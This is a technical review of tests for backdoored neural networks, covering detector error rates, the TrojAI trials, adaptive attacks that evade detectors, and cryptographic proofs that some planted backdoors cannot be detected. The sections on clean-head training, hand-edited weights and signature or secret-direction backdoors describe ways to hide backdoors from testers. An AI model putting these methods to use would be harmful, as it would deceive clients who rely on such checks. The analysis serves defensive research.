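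When backdoors are rare, the false positive rate matters far more than the true positive rate. Catching every backdoored model would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 4.5% to about 4.53%. If HTell's actual false positive rate were 1%, that share would be 9%, and at 4% it would be 2.4%. For half of the flags to be correct at a base rate of one in 1,000, the test could flag at most one clean model in 1,000. Confirming such a low rate would require testing about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms, which is more than any trial described here has used.

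An easier way to reduce false alarms might be to run a different test on the flagged models. A flag from HTell multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 99.03 / 2.11, or about 47. If another equally good test also flagged the model, and the two tests' errors were independent, the probability of a backdoor would rise from 4.5% to 69%. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because the TrojAI programme found that many tests wrongly flag some of the same clean models.

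### TrojAI's hidden test models

TrojAI separated the people who built detectors from the people who built models. Reese and colleagues describe how NIST, the US standards institute, ran the tests. Each research team uploaded its detector in a software container, and NIST ran it on a machine without a network connection. The teams never saw the test models. Sending them out would have been simpler, but researchers could then have inspected them by hand, and the programme's goal was detectors that worked automatically.

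Over the whole programme, the organisers trained 19,264 models, about half with backdoors. The first image round had 1,000 public models for training detectors, 100 hidden test models and another 100 in a holdout set. Teams could submit a detector to the test set roughly every 12 hours and might have learned something about it by trial and error, so the organisers kept the holdout set to check for this.

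In the fourth image round, in February 2021, the organisers looked for overfitting to the public models and for overfitting to the test set through repeated submissions. Several detectors did much better on the public models than on the hidden ones. One team's early submissions were nearly perfect on the public set but poor on both hidden sets, test and holdout. Its next submission did worse on the public models but better on the hidden ones, and met the target for the round. A team's accuracy on its training models was therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on hidden models. Results on the test set were not noticeably better than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions had apparently not leaked much about the test set.

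The organisers also ran detectors from the second, third and fourth rounds on models from the other two rounds. Detectors that did well in their own round often did poorly in the others, although all three rounds used image classifiers and similar synthetic pictures. One team's fourth-round detectors were an exception, working well on the second round's models and fairly well on the third's.

Detectors in TrojAI had to give a probability that a model was backdoored. NIST first scored these probabilities with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. Guessing 0.5 every time scores 0.69, and the target was half of that. Calling a clean model backdoored with a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 2.3, while a probability of 0.999 gives 6.9, although both are the same mistake. Teams learned to cap their probabilities to avoid large penalties. The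 programme later switched to AUC, which measures only how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones. AUC compares detectors more fairly, but a client still has to choose a cut-off, and a high AUC doesn't determine where it should be.

#### Sensitivity to how the model was trained

The organisers compared the accuracy of the better detectors across training settings to find out which models were hard to judge. The table gives results from a 2022 round on image classifiers and another on object detectors, which are networks that also locate the objects in a picture.

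| Round | Setting | Detectors' accuracy | Setting | Detectors' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | Fewer than 15 classes | 76% | More than 15 classes | 87% |
| Object detectors | Fewer than 4 passes over the data | 94% | 4 or more passes | 75% |
| Object detectors | Batches of up to 4 pictures | 92% | Larger batches | 81% |
| Object detectors | Very low learning rate | 68% | Higher learning rate | 85% |
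| Object detectors | No colour distortion in training | 95% | Colour distortion | 79% |

Network design mattered little on average in these rounds, although individual teams' detectors did worse on some designs. One team's detectors judged 95% of ResNet50 classifiers correctly but only 67% of MobileNet ones.

Each round had at most a few hundred test models, and many settings varied at once, so some of these gaps may have other causes. The patterns also changed between rounds. In the February 2021 round, backdoored models with lower accuracy were harder to detect, while in the 2022 classifier round, models with higher accuracy were harder to judge. Still, a contractor chooses the batch size and training length for ordinary reasons, and a cut-off fitted to models trained with a different recipe may be wrong for the model it delivers. A client that can specify the recipe could give the same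 one to whoever trains the calibration models.

### Clean models that look backdoored

The programme's analysts also took the results from each team's best detector and counted the clean models that at least half of the teams misjudged. They found 7 such models out of 50 (14%) in the first image round, 11 out of 144 in the third, 6 out of 144 in the fourth, and only 1 out of 108 in the 2022 classifier round.

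Independent mistakes would rarely coincide this often. If six detectors each wrongly flagged a random 10% of clean models, three or more would flag the same model only 1.6% of the time. A client who runs several tests on such a model will probably get several false alarms, so agreement among the tests is weaker evidence than it looks.

Reese and colleagues suspect that some of these models have natural vulnerabilities, weaknesses that arise in honest training and resemble a backdoor. To find training settings that the misjudged models shared, they compared them with 10,000 random, equally sized groups of clean models. In the fourth round, only the strength of adversarial training stood out, and most of the misjudged models had received the strongest version. This is awkward for clients because adversarial training is a common way to make a network more robust. But the link didn't appear in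 every round, and testing many settings at the 95% level will occasionally produce a link by chance.

The analysts then looked for the vulnerabilities directly. In the 2022 classifier round, which used synthetic pictures of traffic signs, they optimised patches to make both clean and backdoored networks misread the signs. Large patches worked on nearly all networks. Small patches, which covered 5% to 15% of the sign as the planted triggers did, were less reliable. On backdoored networks, some small patches succeeded more than 80% of the time, often because the search had recovered the planted trigger. When the search started from a class that had a trigger, 73% of such patches made the network predict the attacker's target class.

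Apart from these rediscovered triggers, small patches apparently never succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. A high success rate therefore separates a planted backdoor from a natural weakness fairly well, but only for small patches. If larger patches are allowed, a tester will find one that works on almost any clean network.

A natural vulnerability need not be a patch. It can also be a learned shortcut, such as treating grass as a sign of a cow. To measure such weaknesses, Reese and colleagues compare a network's error rates on pictures of one class with and without some incidental property:

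z = (e₁ − e₂) / √( e(1 − e)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of pictures, and *e* the error rate over both groups together. Values beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to arise by chance in a single comparison.

They tried this on a network trained on more than a million satellite pictures to recognise types of site. For military sites, its error rate differed sharply between pictures taken from 8 to 9 o'clock and all others, with a z of −14.3. They had tried many time windows and reported the most extreme result, which exaggerates the score, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a value that large. They have not yet checked whether the networks with high scores are the ones that backdoor detectors wrongly flag.

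## Attackers who know the test

A dishonest contractor can read the published papers on defences, and about 80% of the 183 that Abad and colleagues reviewed come with source code. The contractor can therefore often run the client's test on its own model and keep changing the model until it passes. Such an adaptive attack is harder to detect than the attacks in most of the trials described so far.

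A fair trial tells the attacker everything except the random numbers that the tester will draw. The attacker knows the statistic *T*, the distribution of the probe inputs and the threshold τ, and succeeds by delivering a model θ with

T(θ) ≤ τ, accuracy(θ) ≥ a and attack success rate(θ) ≥ s

Here *a* is the accuracy the client requires and *s* is the lowest success rate at which the backdoor is still useful. Almost any good clean model meets the first two conditions, so a low detection rate doesn't show that an attack beats the test if the attack's success rate has fallen below *s*. It is also a mistake to call the test robust because one mild attack failed to evade it. Researchers should strengthen the attack until it evades the test or until accuracy or attack success falls too low. If they then repair the test, they should evaluate it against an attacker who knows about the repair.

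Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the papers they reviewed consider an adaptive attacker (55% at AI conferences, 67% at security conferences). They warn that considering one does not by itself show that a defence works.

### Triggers designed to evade other defences

Testing a defence on a newer trigger is a weaker check, because the trigger's designers had a different defence in mind. Yu and colleagues tested HTell on two such attacks, Adaptive-patch and LOTUS. Many defences assume that pictures with a trigger produce latent vectors far from those of ordinary pictures. Adaptive-patch reduces this difference by varying the trigger during training and leaving the correct label on some of the triggered pictures. LOTUS uses a separate trigger for each group of pictures, which makes it harder to find one pattern that works on all of them.

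The table shows the results for 44 backdoored and 44 clean models per attack.

| Test | Adaptive-patch models caught | Clean models flagged | LOTUS models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTell | 44 | 1 | 43 | 2 |
| BARBIE | 43 | 14 | 44 | 27 |
| DQ | 43 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| MM-BD | 5 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

HTell probably does well because both attacks change the training images and labels but still let training adjust the head freely, so the target class can take up more of the latent space as usual. An attacker who knew about HTell would first try to restrict the head.

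### A backdoor behind a clean head

Yu and colleagues tried two attacks of that kind, with 140 backdoored models per attack and dataset. In the clean-head attack, the attacker trains a clean model, then freezes its head and trains the backdoor into the backbone. The backbone must then map any image with the trigger to a latent vector that the clean head already assigns to the target class.

This leaves HTell with almost nothing to detect. HTell feeds its probes directly into the head, and a clean head produces the same outputs for them whatever backbone precedes it. No statistic computed from those outputs can distinguish the backdoored model from the clean one.

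In the penalty attack, the attacker trains the whole network but penalises any class whose weights or constant differ much from the average over all classes. Fields and colleagues had considered a similar penalty against their own test. The head needs different weights for different classes to tell them apart, so a strong penalty should reduce accuracy, while a weak one could still let the target class stand out.

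| | Penalty, CIFAR-10 | Penalty, traffic signs | Clean head, CIFAR-10 | Clean head, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models caught | 53.6% | 38.6% | 10.7% | 5.0% |
| Caught with probes one block earlier | 78.6% | 69.3% | 92.1% | 89.3% |
| Change in accuracy, in points | −1.36 | −1.24 | −0.19 | −0.88 |
| Change in attack success rate, in points | −2.16 | −2.57 | +0.49 | +0.52 |

Without these measures, HTell detected 97% of backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and 99% on traffic signs. With the clean head, accuracy fell by 0.19 points, too little for a client to notice, and the backdoor worked slightly more often.

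The few remaining detections are weak evidence that HTell works against this attack. If the head is clean, each one is a false alarm that happened to identify the right class. The 10.7% detection rate on CIFAR-10 is well above HTell's usual false positive rate, perhaps because several models shared a head that HTell happens to flag, or because the attacker fixed only the last layer in models whose head has several.

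DFBScanner reads only the weights of the last layer. When Yu and colleagues tried both attacks on it, it flagged 65.0% of the CIFAR-10 models and 56.7% of the traffic-sign models trained with the penalty. For models with a clean last layer, the rates were 11.7% and 2.5%. These last detections are probably false alarms, because an unchanged last layer holds no trace of the backdoor and DFBScanner flagged 6.06% of clean CIFAR-10 models in the same trial. Yu and colleagues instead conclude that DFBScanner can still detect some of these models.

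Keeping the last layer clean reduced accuracy and attack success more in the DFBScanner trial than in the HTell trial. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 2.73 points and the attack success rate by 9.38 points. Neither paper explains the difference, though the mix of network designs and triggers may have contributed. An attacker may still accept the larger losses if the backdoor works on most triggered pictures.

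### Probing one block earlier

HTell can detect the clean-head attack again if the tester feeds the probes in one block earlier, so that they also pass through the last block of the backbone. The backdoor has to be somewhere in the backbone, and in these models the last block evidently contains much of it. When Yu and colleagues made this change but kept the original settings, detection rose to 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and 89.3% on traffic signs.

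However, the attackers in this trial had not adapted to the moved probes. They kept the head clean because they expected the test there. An attacker who knows where the probes now enter could keep the last block clean too. Yu and colleagues did not test this case.

The tester could then move back another block. Each clean block leaves fewer layers in which the network can learn the backdoor, which should eventually reduce accuracy or attack success. But the earlier layers of an image network respond more to edges and textures than to classes, so an enlarged region for one class is probably harder to see there, and it is unknown how far either side could go.

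Yu and colleagues also give no false positive rate for the moved probes. If they again counted a detection only when the test named the right class, flagging models indiscriminately can't explain the 92.1%, because a guess at the class would be right only about one time in ten. But the test might still flag many clean models.

They add that a clean head would also evade FreeEagle, but they do not report testing this. FreeEagle splits the network much earlier than HTell does, so it might still detect a backdoor in the layers between its split and the head.

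### AMDET: a cue the attacker struggled to remove

In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a better result for AMDET, which tests the text encoders of vision-language models such as CLIP. These encoders turn a caption into a list of vectors, one per token. The backdoors in their trials make the encoder produce the attacker's chosen output, such as the representation of "cat", whenever the caption contains the trigger, so the trigger has to override every other word.

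As a side effect, the override makes the vectors of all the tokens in a triggered caption similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, because most of the information in each vector comes from the trigger. AMDET uses gradients to search for an artificial word vector that has the same effect on ordinary captions.

Clean encoders can have such vectors too, and Wang and colleagues found one in OpenAI's original CLIP. AMDET therefore also checks how the search objective changes around the solution. The objective tends to form a smooth, symmetrical basin there in backdoored encoders and an irregular surface in clean ones.

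In the main trial of 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean encoders, AMDET caught 88.9% of the backdoored ones. The CLIP figures imply that it also flagged about 13% of the clean CLIP encoders, assuming the clean encoders were spread evenly over the settings.

In the adaptive trial, the attacker knew the cue and penalised similarity between tokens while training the backdoor. Wang and colleagues trained 75 models at each penalty strength.

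| Strength of the penalty | Attack success rate | Backdoored models caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 97.45% |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 96.00% |
| 1.0 | 97.5% | 97.14% |

The paper's text gives 97.5% as the detection rate for the strongest penalty, but its table lists that figure as the attack success rate. Either way, the penalty made almost no difference.

AMDET probably held up because the signal it detects is closely tied to how the backdoor works. A trigger that must override the rest of the caption almost inevitably makes the tokens alike, whereas a backdoor in an image classifier can work without an enlarged region in the head. But the trial was mild, because the attacker lost only 2.5 points of attack success, could have used a stronger penalty, and did not try to mislead the check of the area around the solution. The adaptive results also lack a false positive rate.

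### Editing the weights by hand

An attacker who edits weights directly has more control over what a test will find. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) edited trained networks so that neurons responding to the trigger raise the target class's score. They needed 50 to 250 sample images, and editing took a few minutes for standard networks and an hour for a large face-recognition network. The attack succeeded at least 96% of the time on all four datasets and lowered accuracy by at most about 3 points.

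The edited weights stayed within the normal range, and Hong and colleagues found it difficult to identify the networks by looking for outliers. The backdoors also survived attempts at repair. They still worked on at least 88% of triggered pictures after five more passes of training on clean data, and on at least 81% after the researchers removed filters until accuracy had fallen by 5 points.

Evading Neural Cleanse took no special skill. That test looks for a small pattern that works on at least 99% of pictures, so an attacker can make the trigger larger or the backdoor less reliable. Hong and colleagues tried both on digit classifiers:

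- **A larger trigger.** With a checkerboard larger than 12×12 pixels, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor at most 10% of the time, while the attack success rate stayed above 98%. A 12×12 square covers 18% of a digit image, which is the limit that the developers of Neural Cleanse had measured themselves.
- **A less reliable backdoor.** With an 8×8 trigger, the detection rate fell to zero once the attacker let the success rate drop to 93%. The planted trigger itself then no longer reaches the 99% that the search requires.

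An attacker who poisons the training data could also make both changes, so this result is stronger evidence about Neural Cleanse than about editing by hand.

HTell and DFBScanner can detect backdoors that DFBA inserts by editing weights directly. But DFBA is older than both tests, so these results don't show how well the tests would work against an attacker who edits weights to evade them.

### Secret and random probes

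A tester can keep the probes secret or draw new ones for each model. This doesn't help against a clean head, because its outputs on every probe are those a clean model's head would give. It should help more when the attacker has trained the model to pass particular probes. Xu and colleagues' randomised version of MNTD relies on this, and it worked fairly well in their trials.

Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Game of Trojans*, considered a more persistent attacker, who keeps a private copy of the detector and improves the copy and the backdoored model in turn. Let q_C(z) and q_T(z) be the probabilities that a clean and a backdoored model give output *z* to a random probe. If both kinds of model are equally common, the best possible detector puts the probability that *z* came from a clean model at

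h(z) = q_C(z) / ( q_C(z) + q_T(z) )

The attacker benefits from making q_T more like q_C. Once the two are equal, *h* is 0.5 for every output and the detector can only guess. Sahabandu and colleagues prove that this happens if the attacker and the detector both find their best solutions. New probes from the same distribution then don't help the tester, because the two kinds of model match over the whole distribution.

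Real training may not reach that point, but the attack also worked in practice. On three image datasets and one speech-command dataset, it evaded MNTD, Neural Cleanse and two other detectors while keeping accuracy and attack success high. The proof covers only outputs, so two models whose outputs match can still have different weights, and another kind of test might detect that difference.

Retraining the detector against such an attacker may also weaken it against ordinary ones. In an earlier version of the work, *Game of Trojans* (2022), the adaptive models evaded the detector every time. The detector caught ordinary backdoored models on digits and satellite images but missed them on CIFAR-10, possibly because it had specialised in the adaptive attack.

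Secrecy works better when the tester has more to compare the model against. Bai and colleagues' fresh boundary images worked well against an attacker who had seen other such images, but their method requires a trusted copy of the model. Berta and colleagues' mystery shopping test also kept much of its accuracy against providers who knew the method, but it requires a reference pool.

### Combining unlike tests

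A client who runs several tests forces the attacker to pass all of them with the same model. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 attacks against 17 defences and found it "far from trivial" to evade every type of defence. Attacks that hide the trigger in the picture or in the latent vectors often left a few neurons that respond strongly to the trigger, so defences that prune or retrain such neurons could remove the backdoor.

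They then built an attack, Grond, that comes closer. During training, it repeatedly weakens the neurons most involved in the backdoor, which spreads the backdoor across the network. Grond did better than all 12 earlier attacks against nine methods of repair, and it resisted five tests for backdoored models. But all five tests reconstruct triggers. None of them probes the head, and Yu and colleagues did not try HTell on Grond.

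Combining tests adds little if they all examine the same part of the network. HTell, DFBScanner and DQ use different statistics, but a clean head defeats all three. Neural Cleanse would be a more useful addition because it searches for a pattern that changes the model's answers, wherever in the network the backdoor sits. If a small trigger works on nearly every picture, the small mask that Neural Cleanse looks for exists even when the head is clean.

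The attacker could respond with a larger trigger, as Hong and colleagues did. A larger trigger is a problem for an attacker who has to put a sticker on a traffic sign without anyone noticing, but it matters little to one who can send image files straight to the model.

Different kinds of tests can make up for each other's weaknesses, as the Trojan Detection Challenge showed, but more tests also bring more false alarms. If each of five tests independently flags 2.11% of clean models, a client who rejects any model flagged by at least one test will reject about 10% of clean models. Rejecting only models flagged by all five would nearly eliminate false alarms, but an attacker would then have to evade only one test. No one appears to have measured how a varied set of tests performs against an attacker who knows all of them, so it is plausible but unproven that using varied tests makes such an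 attack harder.

The client has the advantage of moving second, because a client who keeps the delivered file can later run tests that nobody had published when the contractor trained the model. Hong and colleagues, who compare the problem to searching a compiled program for malicious code, believe that no test can catch every backdoor but that, for any given backdoored network, some test would catch it. The client's advantage may not always hold, because *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes a backdoor that, under a hardness assumption, would defeat efficient tests even if they were designed with full knowledge of the attack.

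## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will detect, including tests that nobody has invented yet. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate model, then charges applicants for changing a few insignificant digits in their applications so that the model approves the loan.

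### A game between trainer and tester

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a backdoor as two algorithms. The first trains a model and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to turn any input into a nearby one that the model classifies differently. They work mainly with two classes, so an attacker who can change the model's answer can also choose it.

To define undetectability, they compare the backdoored model with one from honest training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* sets this out as a game:

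1. A referee tosses a coin and, depending on the result, produces a clean model or a backdoored one.
2. The tester receives the model. It knows how the attack works, but not the key or the attacker's random numbers.
3. The tester guesses which kind of model it has.

The tester's advantage is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, also called Youden's J. It was 0.97 in HTell's main trial. In the black-box version of the game, the tester can only send inputs and read the outputs. In the white-box version, it can also read every weight.

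A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester has more than a negligible advantage. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, a number that sets, for example, the length of the secret key. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and 1 over any higher power of *n*. The proofs therefore describe what happens as *n* grows, not the detection rate for a network of a particular size.

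### A digital signature as the trigger

The black-box result uses digital signatures. The owner of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the private key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid new signature, even after seeing many others.

The attacker adds a circuit that checks signatures to an existing classifier *h*. The circuit treats each input as three parts: one bit *y*, a signature *q* of *n* bits, and the rest, *u*. The new model is

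h̃(u, y, q) = (−1)^y if q is a valid signature of (u, y), and h(u, y, q) otherwise

To get a chosen answer, the attacker sets *y*, signs (u, y) and writes the signature into the input. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the input. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so a 512-bit signature would fit into the lowest bits of 512 of them without any visible change.

The construction works for every training procedure. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Without the private key, nobody can efficiently find a single input on which h̃ and *h* differ, even if they have both models and can read all the weights.

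However, a tester who reads the weights may notice the circuit, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide. The client would then have good reason to reject the model, despite being unable to produce a triggered input as proof.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

For the white-box result, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to random Fourier features, an older method that trains only the last layer of a small network:

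h(x) = sign( Σ_i w_i · cos( 2π (g_i · x + b_i) ) )

The trainer draws the vectors g_i from a normal distribution and the constants b_i uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Training then sets only the weights w_i.

A dishonest trainer first picks a secret vector *s*, then draws each g_i so that g_i · s is very close to ½, 1½ or another half-integer. Adding *s* to an input shifts the angle inside every cosine by an odd multiple of π, so

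cos( 2π (g_i · (x + s) + b_i) ) ≈ −cos( 2π (g_i · x + b_i) )

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the answer changes too, unless the sum was almost zero. Most entries of *s* can be zero, so the attacker needs to change only a small part of the input.

The rigged vectors lie in thin parallel slices of space, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. Distinguishing them from ordinary, normally distributed vectors is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof assumes that at least one of two such problems is too hard for quantum computers to solve efficiently. One of the two is estimating the length of a lattice's shortest vector. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar assumptions.

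Under this assumption, no efficient tester can recognise the backdoored model, even if it has all the weights and the training data. The trainer uses the agreed data, follows the agreed algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers, so a client who checked every later step would still accept the model. The result also holds for training methods that make the last layer robust to small changes in its inputs, so a client can't establish a model's robustness by testing it.

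The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer that stays fixed during training, while ordinary networks adjust all their layers. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can also recover the key, *s*, by subtracting one from the other. Later work found that anyone can efficiently find input changes at least as effective as those the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner little advantage even though it is undetectable.

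Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. The network's random weights vary slightly more in one secret direction than in others. Two attacks from 2026 build on this backdoor.

### Hidden even from a tester with unlimited computing power

The criticism of the key comes from Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Their own construction, published in July 2026, hides a backdoor even from testers with unlimited computing power. They measure how well it is hidden by total variation distance. If honest training produces the weights *A* with probability density p(A), and dishonest training with density q(A), the distance is

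d(p, q) = ½ ∫ | p(A) − q(A) | dA

The total variation distance between a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time is ½ · (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. This distance equals the largest advantage any test can have, however long it runs. At a distance of 0.1, a test that flags 5% of clean models can flag at most 15% of backdoored ones.

The proof covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the *n* input values by a random matrix with *m* rows, where *m* is much smaller than *n*, and training leaves this matrix unchanged.
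- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they can stretch or shrink the distance between two points only by limited factors.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, as pixel values are.

The trainer picks a secret vector *z* whose entries are all +1 or −1, then draws each row of the matrix *A* so that its product with *z* is almost zero. For any input *x*,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

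so the network gives nearly the same output for *x* and x + z, although every entry has changed. A conventional trigger changes the answer and usually forces a target class. This backdoor keeps the output the same when it should change. An attacker could exploit it against a system that compares outputs to decide whether two pictures show the same thing.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This proof doesn't assume that any problem is computationally hard, but they do need such an assumption to show that nobody without *z* can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are as close as those of the trainer's pair. The trainer's advantage grows roughly as 2^(n/m) / √(nm), divided by the distortion in the later layers. With n = 10,000 inputs and m = 100 rows, √(m/n) is 0.1 and the trainer's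 advantage is about 10²⁷ before distortion.

The paper also shows that the bound on the distance is nearly exact, because a simple test comes close to it. Forcing each row to be almost perpendicular to *z* removes one of its *n* directions of variation, so the sum of the squared entries of *A* tends to be slightly too small. A tester can compute this sum and flag low values.

The demonstration used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and a first layer with 256 rows and 784 inputs. At this size, the backdoor lowers the expected total of the squares by about 0.4 standard deviations, so the best cut-off would flag backdoored models about 16 percentage points more often than clean ones. The factor 2^(n/m) is also only about 8, too small to outweigh the division by √(nm), so the theorem guarantees the trainer no useful advantage here. The demonstration shows that the mechanism works,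 but it doesn't achieve the guarantee in practice.

The theorem does not cover ordinary image classifiers. Their last layers compress many features into a few class scores, so very different latent vectors can produce the same scores, which violates the second condition. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore trained a network that outputs a long list of features and put a separate linear classifier on top, which reached about 89% accuracy.

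### Towards ordinary image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 apply the ReLU idea to networks that people actually use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* includes a proof. The attacker picks a secret direction *s* in the latent space, with few non-zero entries, and optimises a faint trigger that moves latent vectors along it. They then change some of the weight vectors w_j in the fully connected layers:

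- clean reference model: w_j + η_j
- backdoored model: w_j + η_j + ξ_j · s

Here η_j is random noise in every direction and ξ_j is a random number. The attacker gives the target class the largest ξ_j in the last layer, so that the trigger raises that class's score most. To tell the two models apart, a tester must detect a little extra variance along an unknown sparse direction. This is the sparse PCA problem, which researchers believe is hard when the direction is sparse enough and the extra variance small enough. The proof shows that any efficient tester's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, but not that it becomes negligible in the cryptographic sense.

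On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 93.5% to 99.6% of triggered pictures, depending on the network. On traffic signs, its success rate averaged 60.8% to 75.0% and varied widely between runs. Three tests that reconstruct triggers, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12.

The guarantee is weaker than the title suggests, because the clean reference model is a trained model with noise added to its weights, and an honest contractor has no obvious reason to add that noise. The noise barely changes the model's answers, so the paper counts the noisy model as clean, and a test that flags the backdoored model must flag the noisy one about as often. But the proof doesn't rule out a test that detects the noise itself, and false alarms on models that nobody delivers wouldn't matter to the client.

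The measured accuracies also show that the theorem doesn't describe every network in the trial. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the reference model averaged 86.8% accuracy and the backdoored model 78.3%. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, and it would usually tell these two models apart. For a vision transformer, a newer design, the gap was only 0.2 percentage points.

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, build a backdoor without such noise, using the directions in every trained classifier's latent space that already separate one class from another. They insert a linear layer before the output layer and train the network normally. They then find the direction that best separates a source class from a target class and amplify the inserted layer's weights along it. Finally, they merge the inserted layer into the output layer, so the delivered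 network has the agreed design. The trigger is a faint pattern optimised to push pictures of the source class along the amplified direction.

The experiments covered eight pairs of classes for each of two network designs, on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, with ten runs per pair. The table gives the range of averages across the pairs.

| | ResNet18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, backdoored model | 85% to 98% | 87% to 100% |
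| Success of the same trigger on the clean model | 19% to 89% | 0% to 96% |
| Change in accuracy, in points | −9 to 0 | −3 to +1 |
| Attack success rate after pruning | 66% to 100% | 44% to 100% |
| Attack success rate after limiting the size of weights | 35% to 97% | 78% to 100% |
| Attack success rate after adding noise to weights | 55% to 96% | 71% to 100% |
| Pairs for which Neural Cleanse found the target | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

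Eggen and colleagues allowed each repair to reduce accuracy by at most 5%. They also tried SmoothInv, which reconstructs a trigger from a single image, but it also found effective patterns for classes the backdoor did not target.

The second row shows how much the backdoor adds. For one pair of blood cell types, the trigger never worked on the clean transformer but worked on 89% of pictures once the backdoor was added. For one pair of tissue types, the trigger already worked 96% of the time on the clean model, so the backdoor added only four percentage points. Some of the ResNet18 models also lost enough accuracy for a client with a strict target to notice.

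Neural Cleanse's failure to detect these backdoors is weak evidence that they are undetectable. Their triggers work only on images from one source class and spread across the whole image, and Neural Cleanse was already known to detect triggers with either property poorly.

Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that their backdoor is undetectable. In the original ReLU construction, the secret direction is random, but in theirs it separates two known classes, so a tester can estimate it. They still conjecture that for some settings no practical test would detect the backdoor, partly because trained weights already contain strong directions that look much like the planted one.

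### What the proofs mean for probe tests

The theorems show only that certain backdoors escape detection. In its main trial, HTell easily detected the backdoors, most of which came from poisoned training data. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoning the data would usually fail to produce a white-box undetectable backdoor, because existing methods can find traces of the poisoning in the latent vectors.

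How probe tests would fare against the special constructions is mostly a matter of inference. For the signature backdoor, it follows closely from the theorem:

- **Noise images.** A random picture almost never contains a valid signature, so the titration score would be the same as for the original classifier.
- **Trigger reconstruction.** Neural Cleanse and MM-BD would have to forge a signature to find the trigger. There is also no single pattern to find, because each input needs its own signature.
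- **Stored answers.** A host could add the signature circuit to a deployed model, and no picture that the client can efficiently find would reveal the change. Comparing the weights with the client's own copy would.

HTell examines the outputs of the head, so whether it would detect a signature circuit depends on how the attacker builds the circuit into the network. It would find little in the construction of Bogdanov and colleagues, because that construction has no target class.

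It is less settled whether the two attacks on ordinary classifiers can be detected. Both change the last layers, which HTell and DFBScanner examine, but neither paper reports trying a test of this kind. The sparse PCA proof would cover such tests for very wide layers, but it gives no figure for a layer with 512 inputs, so the tests might still detect the attack at that size.

A pool of independently trained clean models doesn't help a tester detect a white-box undetectable backdoor. This too is an inference, but a fairly safe one. The honest training algorithm is efficient, so a tester with the data could train such models, and the theorem covers testers who do. It therefore covers tests that learn their probes or thresholds from clean models.

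### Choosing the random numbers and repeating the training

A client can avoid some of these backdoors by controlling the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the numbers, the trainer could prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers could generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one is honest. In each case, the trainer must also prove that it ran the agreed algorithm with those numbers. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The approach also assumes that the client can specify the whole procedure, so it doesn't suit a client who hires the trainer for its expertise.

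An easier check seems possible for random Fourier features and the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues. The random numbers remain unchanged in the finished model, so a client who drew them can compare the delivered first layer with its own copy. Neither paper proposes this. It would stop the trainer from rigging that layer, but not from tampering with the others. In an ordinary network, training changes the initial weights, so the client can't make the same comparison.

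Letting the client choose the numbers would not by itself stop the two attacks on ordinary classifiers, because the attacker can edit the weights after honest training. The client would also need evidence that the delivered weights are the ones the training produced.

Repeating the training on several servers, as Jia and colleagues propose, could provide some of that evidence, though nobody appears to have tried it on these constructions. It would probably miss a backdoor hidden in the initial weights if the primary server chose them, because the honest servers would start from the same rigged weights and get similar results. The client should therefore draw the initial weights itself. Jia and colleagues prefer to compare the models' answers on reference pictures, but this would miss a signature backdoor, which never changes those answers.

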